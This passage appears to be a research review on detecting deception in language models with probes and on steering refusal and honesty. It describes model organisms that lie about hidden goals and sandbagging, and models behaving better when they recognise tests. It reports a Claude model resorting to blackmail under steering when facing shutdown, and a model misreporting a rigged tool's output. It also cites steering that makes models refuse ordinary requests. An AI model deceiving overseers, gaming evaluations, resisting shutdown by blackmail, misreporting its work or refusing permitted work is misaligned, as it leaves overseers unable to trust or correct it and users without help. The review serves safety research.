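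On the last set, the transferred probe rated lies as more honest than truthful replies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is that the probe may respond to confident assertion rather than truth, which would reverse the ranking because the lies in this set are denials and the honest replies are admissions.

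They also compared training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. No type was best on every test set, and a mixture of all three was not best on any.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, give a more specific explanation for poor probe transfer in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on role-played lies had an AUC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging itself. They then split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and searched for a few that would help on the new task. With about 14 of them, a probe still trained only on role-played lies reached 0.832. The activations already contained the useful information, but ordinary training had put the probe's weight on directions that don't transfer.

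That search used labelled examples of sandbagging, which a real monitor would not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked an AI judge to pick components that seemed general, based on the texts that activated each one most and least. The judge's selection closed 25% of the gap to the best result on sandbagging and 78% on lies about insider trading. Yoo and Skapars did not change any component to see whether the model's behaviour depended on it.

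### When does a false statement count as a lie?

Problems with the tests may partly explain the poor transfer. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because the label depends on a model's beliefs and goals.

A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice misleads her, but it is probably reacting to the name and not aiming to affect what she believes. Testing this would take experiments that vary the circumstances and check whether the behaviour depends on the user's state of mind.

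Role-play also makes it unclear whether a model's false statement is a lie. In one prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who conceals a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. It may therefore have been writing a liar's dialogue, as a novelist would, rather than lying to the reader.

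A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. After MASK prompts, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore have been sincere, even though it contradicts the model's answers elsewhere.

These doubts matter for the harm-pressure questions in Liars' Bench, where mislabeled answers would give even a perfect lie detector a low score. The benchmark counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the prompt mentions no harmful purpose. On an earlier version of the questions, Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so on purpose, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive them. Goel and colleagues traced similar errors in Claude 3.5 Haiku largely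 to a refusal feature that interferes with retrieval. The answer key has problems too. When Cooney and colleagues had an AI model review the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, the reviewer disputed the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest responses.

### Models trained to hide something

Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of real beliefs in seven existing families of model organisms, so they trained 13 of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each has a hidden behaviour that it discusses in its chain of thought but denies in its reply. For instance, one type assumes the user is a woman but says it has no information about the user's gender.

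The researchers kept only transcripts whose chain of thought stated the belief. They also tested the gender beliefs indirectly, with tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of these cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one.

The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when the original Qwen models lied on instruction, but only 0.52 on these organisms' denials. If its false-positive rate stayed near 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it detected about 5% of the lies. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the threshold. The balanced accuracy of a new probe, which reads the activation as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

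These two failures seem to have different causes. When the researchers put the gender secret in a system prompt instead of training it into the model, the older probe still scored at chance, while the new one scored 0.85. The older probe apparently cannot detect this kind of lie at all, whereas fine-tuning weakened the new one.

An AI judge that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82, but the selection of transcripts favoured it. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose.

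### A narrower target and a larger training set

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results on seven of these organisms. The researchers, who work at the organisation FAR.AI, set intent aside and try to detect knowing falsehoods. By their definition, a response contains one if it asserts a statement that the model, given everything earlier in the context, believes to be false. The statement may even happen to be true. They accept any of three kinds of evidence about belief:

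- **Contextual evidence.** The context clearly states the fact, for example in the output of a tool.
- **Neutral elicitation.** The context contains some pressure to say something false, and with that pressure removed and as little else changed as possible, the model very probably states the fact.
- **Training-instilled belief.** The model learned to predict a body of text so well that it must have internalised the fact.

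A falsehood is contextual if a reader can identify it from the transcript alone. Other falsehoods, such as a model's denial that it has a hidden goal, are introspective, and labelling them requires knowledge about the model.

Contextual falsehoods are easy to collect because the same label applies to every model. The team's dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three quarters of them take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply may be "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting the word alone. It has to use information in the activations about how the reply relates to the earlier answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

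They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. The one with the fewest built-in assumptions, the axial probe, is itself a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers. For a 27-billion-parameter model it has about 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 31,000 for the linear version. To score a denial, they usually append "Did you respond truthfully?", write in each possible reply, and compute

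contrast = (probe score with "Yes.") − (probe score with "No.")

If the denial was a lie, "Yes." is the false reply, so the contrast should be high. The subtraction cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

More data improved performance, which was still rising at 153,000 transcripts on the task of spotting sabotage by AI agents. Adding more families without more transcripts helped little, except in small training sets. This may be relevant to the disappointing results Moustafa and colleagues got from a mixture of lie types, since they used only 1,000 examples from that source.

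The narrower target meets some of the objections about labelling. It removes the need to establish intent, and the contextual test avoids inferring a belief in one conversation from behaviour in another. The other two tests are more vulnerable to the objections. Neutral elicitation works only if removing the pressure leaves the belief unchanged, which Gemini's claim to be Qwen calls into question. The training test works only if the model could not have learned the same responses as a reflex. The definition also leaves open whether a model asserts the lines of a character it plays, which matters because the training data include instructed lies and disreputable personas. Smith and colleagues considered known falsehoods a promising target, but warned that each problem they had raised would recur for belief.

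Neutral elicitation at least works well on exam questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then used a hint to make it change its answer. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. In seven larger models, the axial probe flagged 53% to 97% of the false replies, with false-positive rates of 0% to 7%.

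### The same denial from two models

The most striking result comes from comparing two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. The researchers removed the chains of thought, which made the transcripts structurally identical. A monitor that reads only the text, however capable, has no evidence to distinguish the lies from the true denials. The axial probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials.

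Two organisms have different weights, so the probe could be reacting to some difference between them other than honesty. A second test therefore uses a single organism, whose system prompt states whether the user is an enterprise customer or on the free tier. With enterprise customers, the model steers questions about graphics processors towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With free users, it behaves like the original model. On the enterprise tier, the probe distinguished the false denials from the same organism's true denials of other goals with an AUC of 0.997, and caught 94% of the false ones. On the free tier, where the weights are the same but the goal is inactive, it flagged only 2% of the denials about Bird Labs.

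This control is a good one, but two doubts remain. First, the AUC on the free tier was 0.745, well above chance, so the probe still tended to score denials about Bird Labs as more suspicious than denials about other goals. Some trace of the belief may survive, or the probe may respond partly to a topic that training made prominent. Second, on the enterprise tier, the model has an active goal whenever it lies about it, so the test cannot show which of the two the probe detects. Confessions could help separate them, since the model admits its goal when it receives a secret password. A probe that detects lying should give those confessions a low score, while one that detects an active goal should not.

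The other organisms gave weaker results. Across all eight, the axial probe's median AUC was 0.91, and its median recall was 40% at a false-positive rate of 2%. It caught 25% of the lies told by the organism that assumes the user is a man, and 17% of those told by one that secretly promotes itself.

Comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "No" and "Yes" after the question "Did you respond truthfully?" was much simpler and worked about as well. This self-report had the same median AUC and a median recall of 39%, with an AUC of 0.99 on the Bird Labs lies. The model's next-token probabilities can often reveal these lies even though the text of its denial cannot.

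The newer work only partly overturns Cooney and colleagues' negative result. On their seven types of organism, the axial probe had a median AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for their best probe. Linear probes trained on FIBS and limited to one layer reached 0.74 to 0.86, so the axial design explains about half or all of the gap, depending on the layer. But the axial probe had access to the chain of thought, where the goal is often explicit, and the comparison included only organisms built on the newer Qwen model.

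The clearest failure came with an organism that gives wrong answers to maths questions in English and denies doing so, where the axial probe's AUC was 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe that it underperforms during that conversation. In their tests, an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, caught only 6% of these lies. The probe's AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained one of the organism's sabotaged answers.

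Their explanation is plausible, but the organism's chain of thought includes statements that it was trained to underperform, and both teams treat such statements as grounds for calling a denial a lie. The reasoning here indicates a belief, but the activations show little sign of one. If a miss by the probe can count as evidence that the model had no belief, it is hard to say what would show that the probe was wrong.

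### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose the probe works in deployment exactly as it did on the two organisms, with 94% recall and 3% false alarms, and that one answer in a thousand is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, there are 100 lies, of which the probe flags 94. It also flags 3% of the 99,900 honest answers, or 2,997. The chance that an alarm is real is

94 / (94 + 2,997) ≈ 0.03

About 97 out of 100 alarms would be false, despite the AUC of 0.995. The false-positive rate matters more here than recall. The older linear probe, by its corrected figures, has 73.2% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. About 7% of its alarms would be real, even though it misses over a quarter of the lies. With 94% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, nearly half of the alarms would be real.

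A 3% chance is still about thirty times the starting rate. A company could use the probe to select 3% of answers for closer review and expect to find most of the lies among them, but a single alarm would not prove that its model had lied.

### Features labelled "deception"

Sparse autoencoders often contain features with labels such as "deception and manipulation". If those features became active during lies, they could be used to detect lying without training a probe. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether they do, using an adapted version of the party game Secret Hitler. The model plays the hidden leader of one faction, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

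In a Gemma model, most features with labels related to deception stayed inactive during the lies. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. Turning more than 100 such features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the model from lying, but changing features for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

These results are preliminary, since some models had as few as two trials, and a party game is open to the objection about role-play. They are also what we might expect. A feature's label comes from the texts that activate it most, so a "deception" feature may respond to text about deception. But a model can falsely claim to belong to the other faction without writing or representing anything about deception.

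DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. In a simulated trading task, the overall pattern of feature activity separated responses that made an illegal insider trade from refusals. But the features that differed most concerned things like quantity fields and code for executing trades. The pattern distinguishes placing a trade from declining to place one, a difference already visible in the text, so it is weak evidence about deception.

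In a more controlled comparison, Moustafa and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on ordinary activations and on SAE features from the same layer of Gemma-2-27B. When they trained and tested within a single Liars' Bench set, the two AUCs were never more than 0.03 apart. The SAE thus keeps most of the information that separates lies from honest answers but makes it no easier for a probe to find. If this holds for other models, the problem in *The Secret Agenda* was probably the labels rather than the features. The transferred probes are of little use for comparing activations with features, since neither version did much better than chance on three of the four sets.

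### Does a hit mean that the truth was competing?

When a probe trained on unrelated falsehoods flags a model's denial of its own hidden goal, the best explanation is that the model represents the denial as false. This does not show that a competing pathway was promoting a truthful answer.

The probe can respond without competition between internal pathways. Most of the FIBS transcripts came from other models or from fixed templates, so the model under study was reading false replies it had not generated. It also did not generate the "Yes." that researchers insert after a denial. A signal that appears when a model only reads a falsehood in its own turn may be a response to a contradiction in the text.

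The axial probe also has a timing problem. It takes its score at the last token of the reply, after the model has written the false words, so the signal it measures played no part in choosing them. The model may have represented the falsity only once the sentence was complete. Smith and colleagues add that lies need not share an internal signature. A chess program can often make the same kind of attack without containing a feature for it, because it chooses each move through a new search.

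The self-report results come closer to competition as defined in terms of logits. When a model is asked whether it responded truthfully, "No" scores higher relative to "Yes" if it lied than if it told the truth. Information about the lie therefore reaches the output and favours an admission, but this happens when the model answers the follow-up question, not during the original denial.

To find a truthful pathway that competes with the lie, researchers would have to measure the truth signal at the token where the denial begins and then weaken it. If the signal was promoting an admission, weakening it should make the denial more likely. Jayabahu's opposite experiment is not encouraging, since strengthening the truth signal left nearly all the lies in place.

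## What does activation steering show about honesty, refusal and compliance?

Strengthening a truth signal barely reduced lying in Jayabahu's model, but refusal vectors can make a model refuse almost everything or answer most of the requests it would normally refuse. One possible explanation is that refusal competes with compliance inside the model, as honesty does with lying, and that a steering vector strengthens one side. Whether steering experiments support this explanation depends on what they can prove.

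### What a successful vector proves

If adding a vector to a model's activations makes it refuse, then that change was enough to cause refusal at that layer and strength. This doesn't show that the model uses the same direction when it refuses without steering, because it may normally refuse through a different mechanism.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested both claims in Qwen2.5-7B. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the activation's coordinate along the direction is

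z = v·h

In steering experiments, researchers change z and measure the effect on behaviour. To find out whether the model relies on z, they can take one run that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, copy only z from one run into the other, and measure how much of the difference in behaviour carries over.

The two sycophancy tests indicate that a direction can give good control over a behaviour without accounting for most of it. Steering against a sycophancy direction lowered the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, more than two thirds of the way to the score of about 23 it got when told not to be sycophantic. The researchers then took the model's state under an instruction to be sycophantic and replaced only the coordinate along that direction with its value from a matched run under the opposite instruction. This removed 30% of the instruction's effect on which answer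 the model preferred. Replacing everything except the coordinate removed 49%, and replacing the whole state removed 81%. The two tests used different measures of sycophancy, so their results are not strictly comparable.

Refusal looked more like a single quantity. Ablating 3,000 connections upstream of layer 15 lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating random connections barely changed them. Restoring only the refusal coordinate at layer 15 raised the log-odds to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. However, the researchers chose those connections because they carry the refusal coordinate, so we would expect ablating them to damage mainly that coordinate. They therefore limit their conclusion to this ablation and do not claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

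### The controls that steering needs

Any large disturbance can change what a model writes, so researchers compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same size. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models with vectors built to make them readier to act, for example by calling a software tool. Eleven became significantly readier to act, but only four of those also passed both of the study's controls: a comparison with other vectors of equal size, and a test with the refusal, sycophancy and engagement directions removed from the vector.

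A second control is a dose curve, which shows the behaviour at many steering strengths. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards personas that it normally rejects, such as a narcissist. They also put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. Their model of the results is

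log-odds of a persona answer = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Each unit of steering therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. On steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

A constant shift in log-odds can look abrupt when we plot probabilities. Suppose a model gives an answer 1% of the time and each dose of the vector adds 2 to its log-odds. One dose raises the probability to 7%, two doses to 36% and three to 80%. A sudden change in behaviour is therefore no evidence that the vector acts like an on/off switch. At high strengths the effect stopped following this curve, so a result from one very strong dose may fall outside the range where the rule holds. In Phi-4-mini, steering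 had no clear effect at all.

Average results can also hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the standard difference-in-means method pushes behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. It attributes this to a small "sharp" component of the steering vector; the model's output is unusually sensitive to changes along this component. The component makes up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, but steering along it alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53–100% of inputs across the 36 conditions tested. Researchers should therefore report how many prompts shifted in each direction.

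Tests on harmless prompts show whether a steering vector improves a model's judgement or only makes it refuse more. When Cheng and colleagues added their refusal vectors, three models refused 97–100% of 100 ordinary instructions, so the vectors increased refusals without improving judgement. The same was true of nearly all of Joad and colleagues' refusal directions.

Vectors for other traits can affect refusal too. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), vectors that made jailbreaks more successful, such as one for sycophancy, pointed partly against the refusal direction, while those that made jailbreaks less successful pointed partly along it. If an honesty vector also made a model more compliant, it could be because the vector pointed partly against the refusal direction, so we could not conclude that honesty and refusal were competing.

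Finally, the vector may promote a particular word. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions so that "No" meant the model should act. Most of the shift they had trained into four models changed sign, so on these questions it was largely a preference for saying "Yes". Refusal experiments that track only the token "I" have the same weakness.

### How a refusal vector reaches the output

Cheng and colleagues found that a circuit containing about 10% of the connections after the steered layer carries 85% of the effect of refusal steering. The circuit's size alone is unlikely to explain this. Random circuits twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect in the models tested this way, and the connections left out of the circuit carried almost none. They also trained two more refusal vectors by different methods. The vectors pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10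 to 0.42), but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others.

They then blocked different routes through the network. The table gives the average loss of steering performance across three models, counting both induced refusals and induced compliance.

| What the researchers blocked | Loss |
|---|---|
| Changes to where attention heads attend | 8.83% |
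| Changes to what attention heads copy | 64.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.17% |

Individual tests varied around the 8.83% figure, from 3% in one test of Gemma 2 2B to 15% in one test of Llama 3.2 3B. Some of what the heads copy is easy to interpret. For example, one Gemma head turned the vector into an output that promotes words like "forbidden". Another head worked against the rest by removing harm-related concepts during steering, so the network partly counteracted even an artificial push towards refusal. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to inefficiency in the vector, possibly because the model represents several concepts along the same directions.

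A model's own refusal features may work through a different mechanism than these steering vectors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "refuse and redirect" feature acted by changing where attention heads attended, the mechanism that mattered least for the steering vectors. The models and tasks differ, but this is a good reason not to assume that a steering circuit is the model's own refusal circuit.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu reached the same conclusion with Qwen2.5-7B. They traced how steering against refusal changes a whole response, and found a graph with 8,000 of the 194,117 connections after the steered layer, or 4.12%. They then tested it on 64 new harmful prompts:

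- Without steering, the model refused 98.4% of them. With full steering, it refused 3.1%.
- When the steering could act only through the graph, the model refused 9.4%, which preserves 93.4% of the effect. A random graph of matching size preserved none of it.
- When the steering could act through everything except the graph, refusals returned to 98.4%. Blocking a random graph instead left them at 7.8%.

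The graph is sufficient and necessary for this intervention. But the researchers found it by comparing steered runs with unsteered ones, so it contains whatever responds to the added vector. They state that it need not be the only circuit for natural refusal.

*Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that the entries of a refusal vector in an 80-billion-parameter reasoning model shrink only gradually from largest to smallest. It concludes that refusal is spread over many dimensions and does not lie in a single direction, but this inference is weak because a vector is one direction however many of its entries are large. We also don't know whether all the entries are needed. In Llama 3.2 3B, Cheng and colleagues kept only 9 of a refusal vector's 3,072 entries and lost about 5% of the effect on one set of harmful requests.

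### Why similar features steer differently

Another problem with steering single features is that similar features can have different effects, as the two "green" features did. To tell such features apart, Goel, Kauvar and Turner suggest looking at the later features each one connects to. When they gave an AI model this information along with the texts that activate each feature, its score for ranking the influential feature (where 0 is perfect) improved from 0.457 to 0.381. Adding the words that each feature promotes improved the score to 0.355, so the method is useful but still far from reliable.

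Steering may also fail because the researchers chose the wrong prompt. Suppressing the "green" feature did not affect the model's answer about grass, but it made the model give the code for blue when asked for the numerical colour code for green.

They applied the same idea to several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Only one feature had later connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening that one feature led the model to resort to blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect. This shows that the feature can cause blackmail, but not whether it was already promoting blackmail but was outweighed when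 the unsteered model refused.

### Steering towards honesty

Researchers have steered models along directions associated with honesty and truth since at least 2023 (Zou et al., *Representation Engineering*; Li et al., *Inference-Time Intervention*). Huan and colleagues built an honesty vector from 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking Llama-3.1-8B for a truthful statement and the other for an untruthful one. They took the main direction of difference between the paired activations and applied it in layers 10 to 15, around the layers that their earlier experiments had linked to lying.

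When the researchers told the model to lie, it gave honest answers 20% of the time. Steering towards honesty raised this to 60%, and steering the other way lowered it to zero. The vector may not have strengthened honesty itself, though. The paired prompts contain different instructions, so the vector probably includes the model's representation of the instruction to lie. Steering towards honesty would subtract that representation, which could make the model behave as though nobody had told it to lie.

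Steering had small but noticeable side effects. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, was 61.3% without steering, 59.4% and 59.7% at two strengths of honesty steering, and 57.1% with a moderate push towards lying. A vector that affected only honesty should not lower exam accuracy, so some of the drop is probably due to general disturbance of the model.

Huan and colleagues then tested a setting where lying could increase sales. The model played a salesperson who knew a product's strengths and weaknesses, and talked to a simulated buyer for three rounds. Each conversation received a score for honesty and a score for sales. The researchers first varied the salesperson's personality through the prompt, and found that the best sales score at each level of honesty fell as honesty rose.

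Adding the honesty vector to these agents made them more honest and usually worse at selling. However, they sold more than equally honest agents that were only prompted. Steering towards lying did not improve on prompting alone at most levels of honesty, although it did raise sales further at the most dishonest end.

This trade-off is weak evidence of a drive to be honest competing with a drive to sell. A buyer who hears about a product's flaws is less likely to buy it, so honesty would reduce sales even if the agent had no internal conflict. The improved curve also doesn't fit the idea that the prompts and the vector adjusted the same balance, since both would then have moved the agent along the same curve. Perhaps the prompts had unwanted side effects, such as making the agent blunt.

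The team also made separate vectors for different kinds of lie. One runs from white lies to malicious lies, and another from leaving things out to stating falsehoods. Applying the honesty vector together with the malicious-lie vector made the model's insults less fanciful but still unkind. So steering can change a lie in other ways besides making it more or less honest.

### The tests on Claude Opus 4.6

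Most of this research used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports steering on a much more capable model, which was among the strongest at its release in February 2026. Anthropic wanted to find out whether the model behaved well in safety tests only because it recognised them as tests.

The researchers built four vectors from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation with a user. They subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the usual size of an activation, which was roughly the most they could use before the model's outputs became odd. Their controls were vectors from pairs of sentences with no bearing on safety, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. These controls are in one way stricter than random vectors, because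 they represent differences in meaning that the model encodes.

Suppressing the testing-versus-conversation vector made the model mention less often that it might be in a test, and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. The increase was largest for cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts, while effects on power-seeking and unprompted deception of users were smaller. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. When a system prompt in a separate evaluation asked the model to subtly mislead the user, its scores for going along with the deception stayed near zero under every vector. So did its rates of blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research.

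Anthropic offers two explanations for the rise in cooperation with misuse. The model may behave better when it classifies a request as a test, in which case it may help with more misuse in deployment than the tests suggest. Alternatively, assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, so suppressing the vector would make it worse at recognizing harmful requests. In that case, the same assessment could still help the model recognize misuse in deployment.

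The scores near zero are only partly reassuring. In the blackmail test, the researchers used an activation oracle to look for unspoken awareness of the test in the model. Steering reduced this awareness substantially, but it remained fairly common. The experiment therefore doesn't show what Opus 4.6 would do if it were convinced the situation was real.

They also tested whether refusal was hiding dangerous knowledge in Opus 4.6. Suppressing refusal vectors had no significant effect on the model's accuracy on two sets of biology questions, one about laboratory protocols and one about molecular cloning. Unlike the questions that revealed harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these did not state a harmful purpose. The null result is evidence against hidden knowledge on these questions, provided that suppressing the same vectors at the same strength reduces refusals of requests that the model normally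 refuses. Without that check, the intervention may have been too weak to reveal hidden knowledge.

### A balance or a moving threshold?

A smooth trade-off between refusal and compliance is what we would expect from two opposed drives. Let R be the strength of the drive to refuse and C the strength of the drive to comply, so that

log-odds of refusal = R − C

But we would expect the same trade-off from a model with a single estimate x of how harmful a request is, and a threshold t above which it tends to refuse:

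log-odds of refusal = x − t

Subtracting 2 from R, adding 2 to C and raising t by 2 all change the log-odds by the same amount, so we can't tell from a dose curve for refusal which of the three happened. The usual way of making a steering vector adds to the problem. Subtracting one average activation from another always produces a vector with refusal at one end and compliance at the other, however the model represents them. Huan and colleagues similarly assumed that white lies and malicious lies have opposite directions.

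Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can at least separate a changed threshold from changed recognition. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily.

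*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured discriminability (d′) and response bias (c) in 13 models under different system prompts. In every model, c was lower under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, averaging 0.302 against 0.553. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. If d′ is 2.4, close to the reported averages, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The evidence is weakest for the three proprietary models, which the researchers tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

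These results concern prompts, but Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. The models became more willing to act, but their ability to tell which cases called for action did not change significantly. That is less surprising given that the steering strengths were chosen to keep this ability roughly stable. Better evidence comes from five outside benchmarks, where AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

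A stable d′ is mainly evidence against the vector having changed what the model recognises. It doesn't show whether steering moved a threshold or added a constant to one of two competing drives. Measuring d′ would also help explain the Opus 4.6 result. If suppressing the evaluation vector lowered refusals of both safe and unsafe requests without changing d′, the model had become more willing to comply. If d′ fell, the model had become worse at telling misuse from ordinary use.

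Other findings do not fit a simple threshold, though they don't establish two drives either. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* reports that steering pushes some prompts the wrong way, which should not happen if steering only moved a threshold. *Beyond a Single Direction* found that steering reversed more of a reasoning model's refusals when the researchers removed its original chain of thought than when they left it in place. That suggests a second source of refusal, but both sources could still feed into one decision. In the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, evidence from the prompt and evidence from steering added together.

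Researchers could tell the two accounts apart by using a third response, such as a clarifying question. Suppose refusing and complying each have a score of 2, asking a question has a score of 0, and the scores are converted to probabilities like logits. One vector lowers the refusal score by 2, and another raises the compliance score by 2.

| | Refuse | Comply | Ask a question |
|---|---|---|---|
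| No steering | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Refusal score lowered by 2 | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| Compliance score raised by 2 | 12% | 87% | 2% |

Both vectors change the odds of refusing versus complying by the same factor, but the first makes clarifying questions more common and the second makes them less common. If the model had only one harm estimate and one threshold, doses that shift those odds equally should also produce the same share of questions. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that models give intermediate responses, including clarifying questions and limited safe help, and that system prompts change how often they do so.

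The experiment would need vectors constructed in a way that does not predetermine the result. Researchers could get one vector by subtracting the average activation before clarifying questions from the average before refusals, and the other by subtracting it from the average before compliant answers. They would also have to add the vectors well before the last layers, since a vector that directly raises the probability of "I" or "Sure" would produce the same pattern of percentages without affecting any earlier decision.

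## What happens when a remembered answer and a computed answer disagree?

During training, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the answer to a maths problem was 24 and then wrote 48 because of an error in the training data. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing and describes it in the same system card as the steering tests. The case is easier to interpret than most of the earlier cases, in which researchers had to infer from a model's activations where a pathway came from.

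The problem asked for the area S of a triangle. In its chain of thought, the model reached −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but wrote 48. It redid the multiplication and got 24, but gave a final answer of 48. It then wrote that it kept writing 48 "by accident", corrected itself, and wrote 48 again. After several more rounds, it suggested that a demon had possessed it. Its reply to the user derived S = 24 but gave the area as 48 in the next sentence.

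### Where the two answers came from

The label for this problem was wrong, so training had given the model a higher reward for answering 48. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each response changes the model's weights in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × (gradient of log p(response))

When a response earns an above-average reward, the whole response becomes more likely, whether its reasoning is good or bad. Rewarding the answer 48 would therefore strengthen any connection from the wording of this problem to that number, while correctly labelled problems strengthened sound arithmetic.

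Anthropic found signs of the first connection inside the model. An attribution graph for the answer "48" led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was processing the problem. When given the activation at one token of the problem, an activation oracle produced descriptions such as "the standard answer is 48".

The early activity alone does not prove that the model had memorised the answer, because models can also work out an answer silently as they read. A silent error by a factor of two would also produce 48, and whoever made the label might have made the same error. However, Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, which chance errors by the model would not explain. Running a snapshot of the model from before it trained on this problem would directly test whether it had memorised the answer.

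The oracle's wording is weaker evidence than it looks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found that a related tool, which describes activations in words, made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate. Its claims about general themes were more reliable than those about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. By that standard, the oracle's suggestion that the model recognised a classic geometry problem deserves more trust than the number. However, the number also matches the training label, which independently supports it.

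### Why the model goes back and forth

The written answer can alternate even if neither pathway changes in strength. Suppose that the memorised pathway adds 6 to the logit of "48", the derivation adds 5 to the logit of "24", and no other token matters. The model then writes "48" 73% of the time and "24" 27% of the time, so sampling alone would produce both. If a correction such as "NO" in the text adds 2 to the logit of "24", the percentages reverse. The real transcript contains "The answer is" followed by 48 and, a few words later, the same phrase followed by 24.

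This example is invented because Anthropic does not report the probabilities of the two numbers at each position. It also does not report what happens when the "say 48" feature is suppressed. If suppressing it made the model write 24 consistently, that would show that the feature caused the errors.

Even without these tests, this is unusually clear evidence of competition, because anyone can check the arithmetic, the wrong reward explains the rival answer, and both answers appear in the text. In the word-puzzle case, the researchers needed next-token probabilities and a graph to find the two tendencies.

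We learn less about refusal and deception from this case, because the model was willing to answer and its reply showed the derivation that contradicted its result. The final 48 might count as a knowing falsehood under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, but it was hardly an attempt to mislead anyone. The conflict was between a memorised number and a calculation, and whether such a trained habit counts as a motive is a separate question.

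### A remembered answer that was right

Opus 4.6 also produced the opposite case, in which the answer from memory was correct. The researchers gave it a simple calculation whose answer was 491, told it to use a code tool, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. The system prompt said users could not see the tool's output, but it also told the model to report results accurately.

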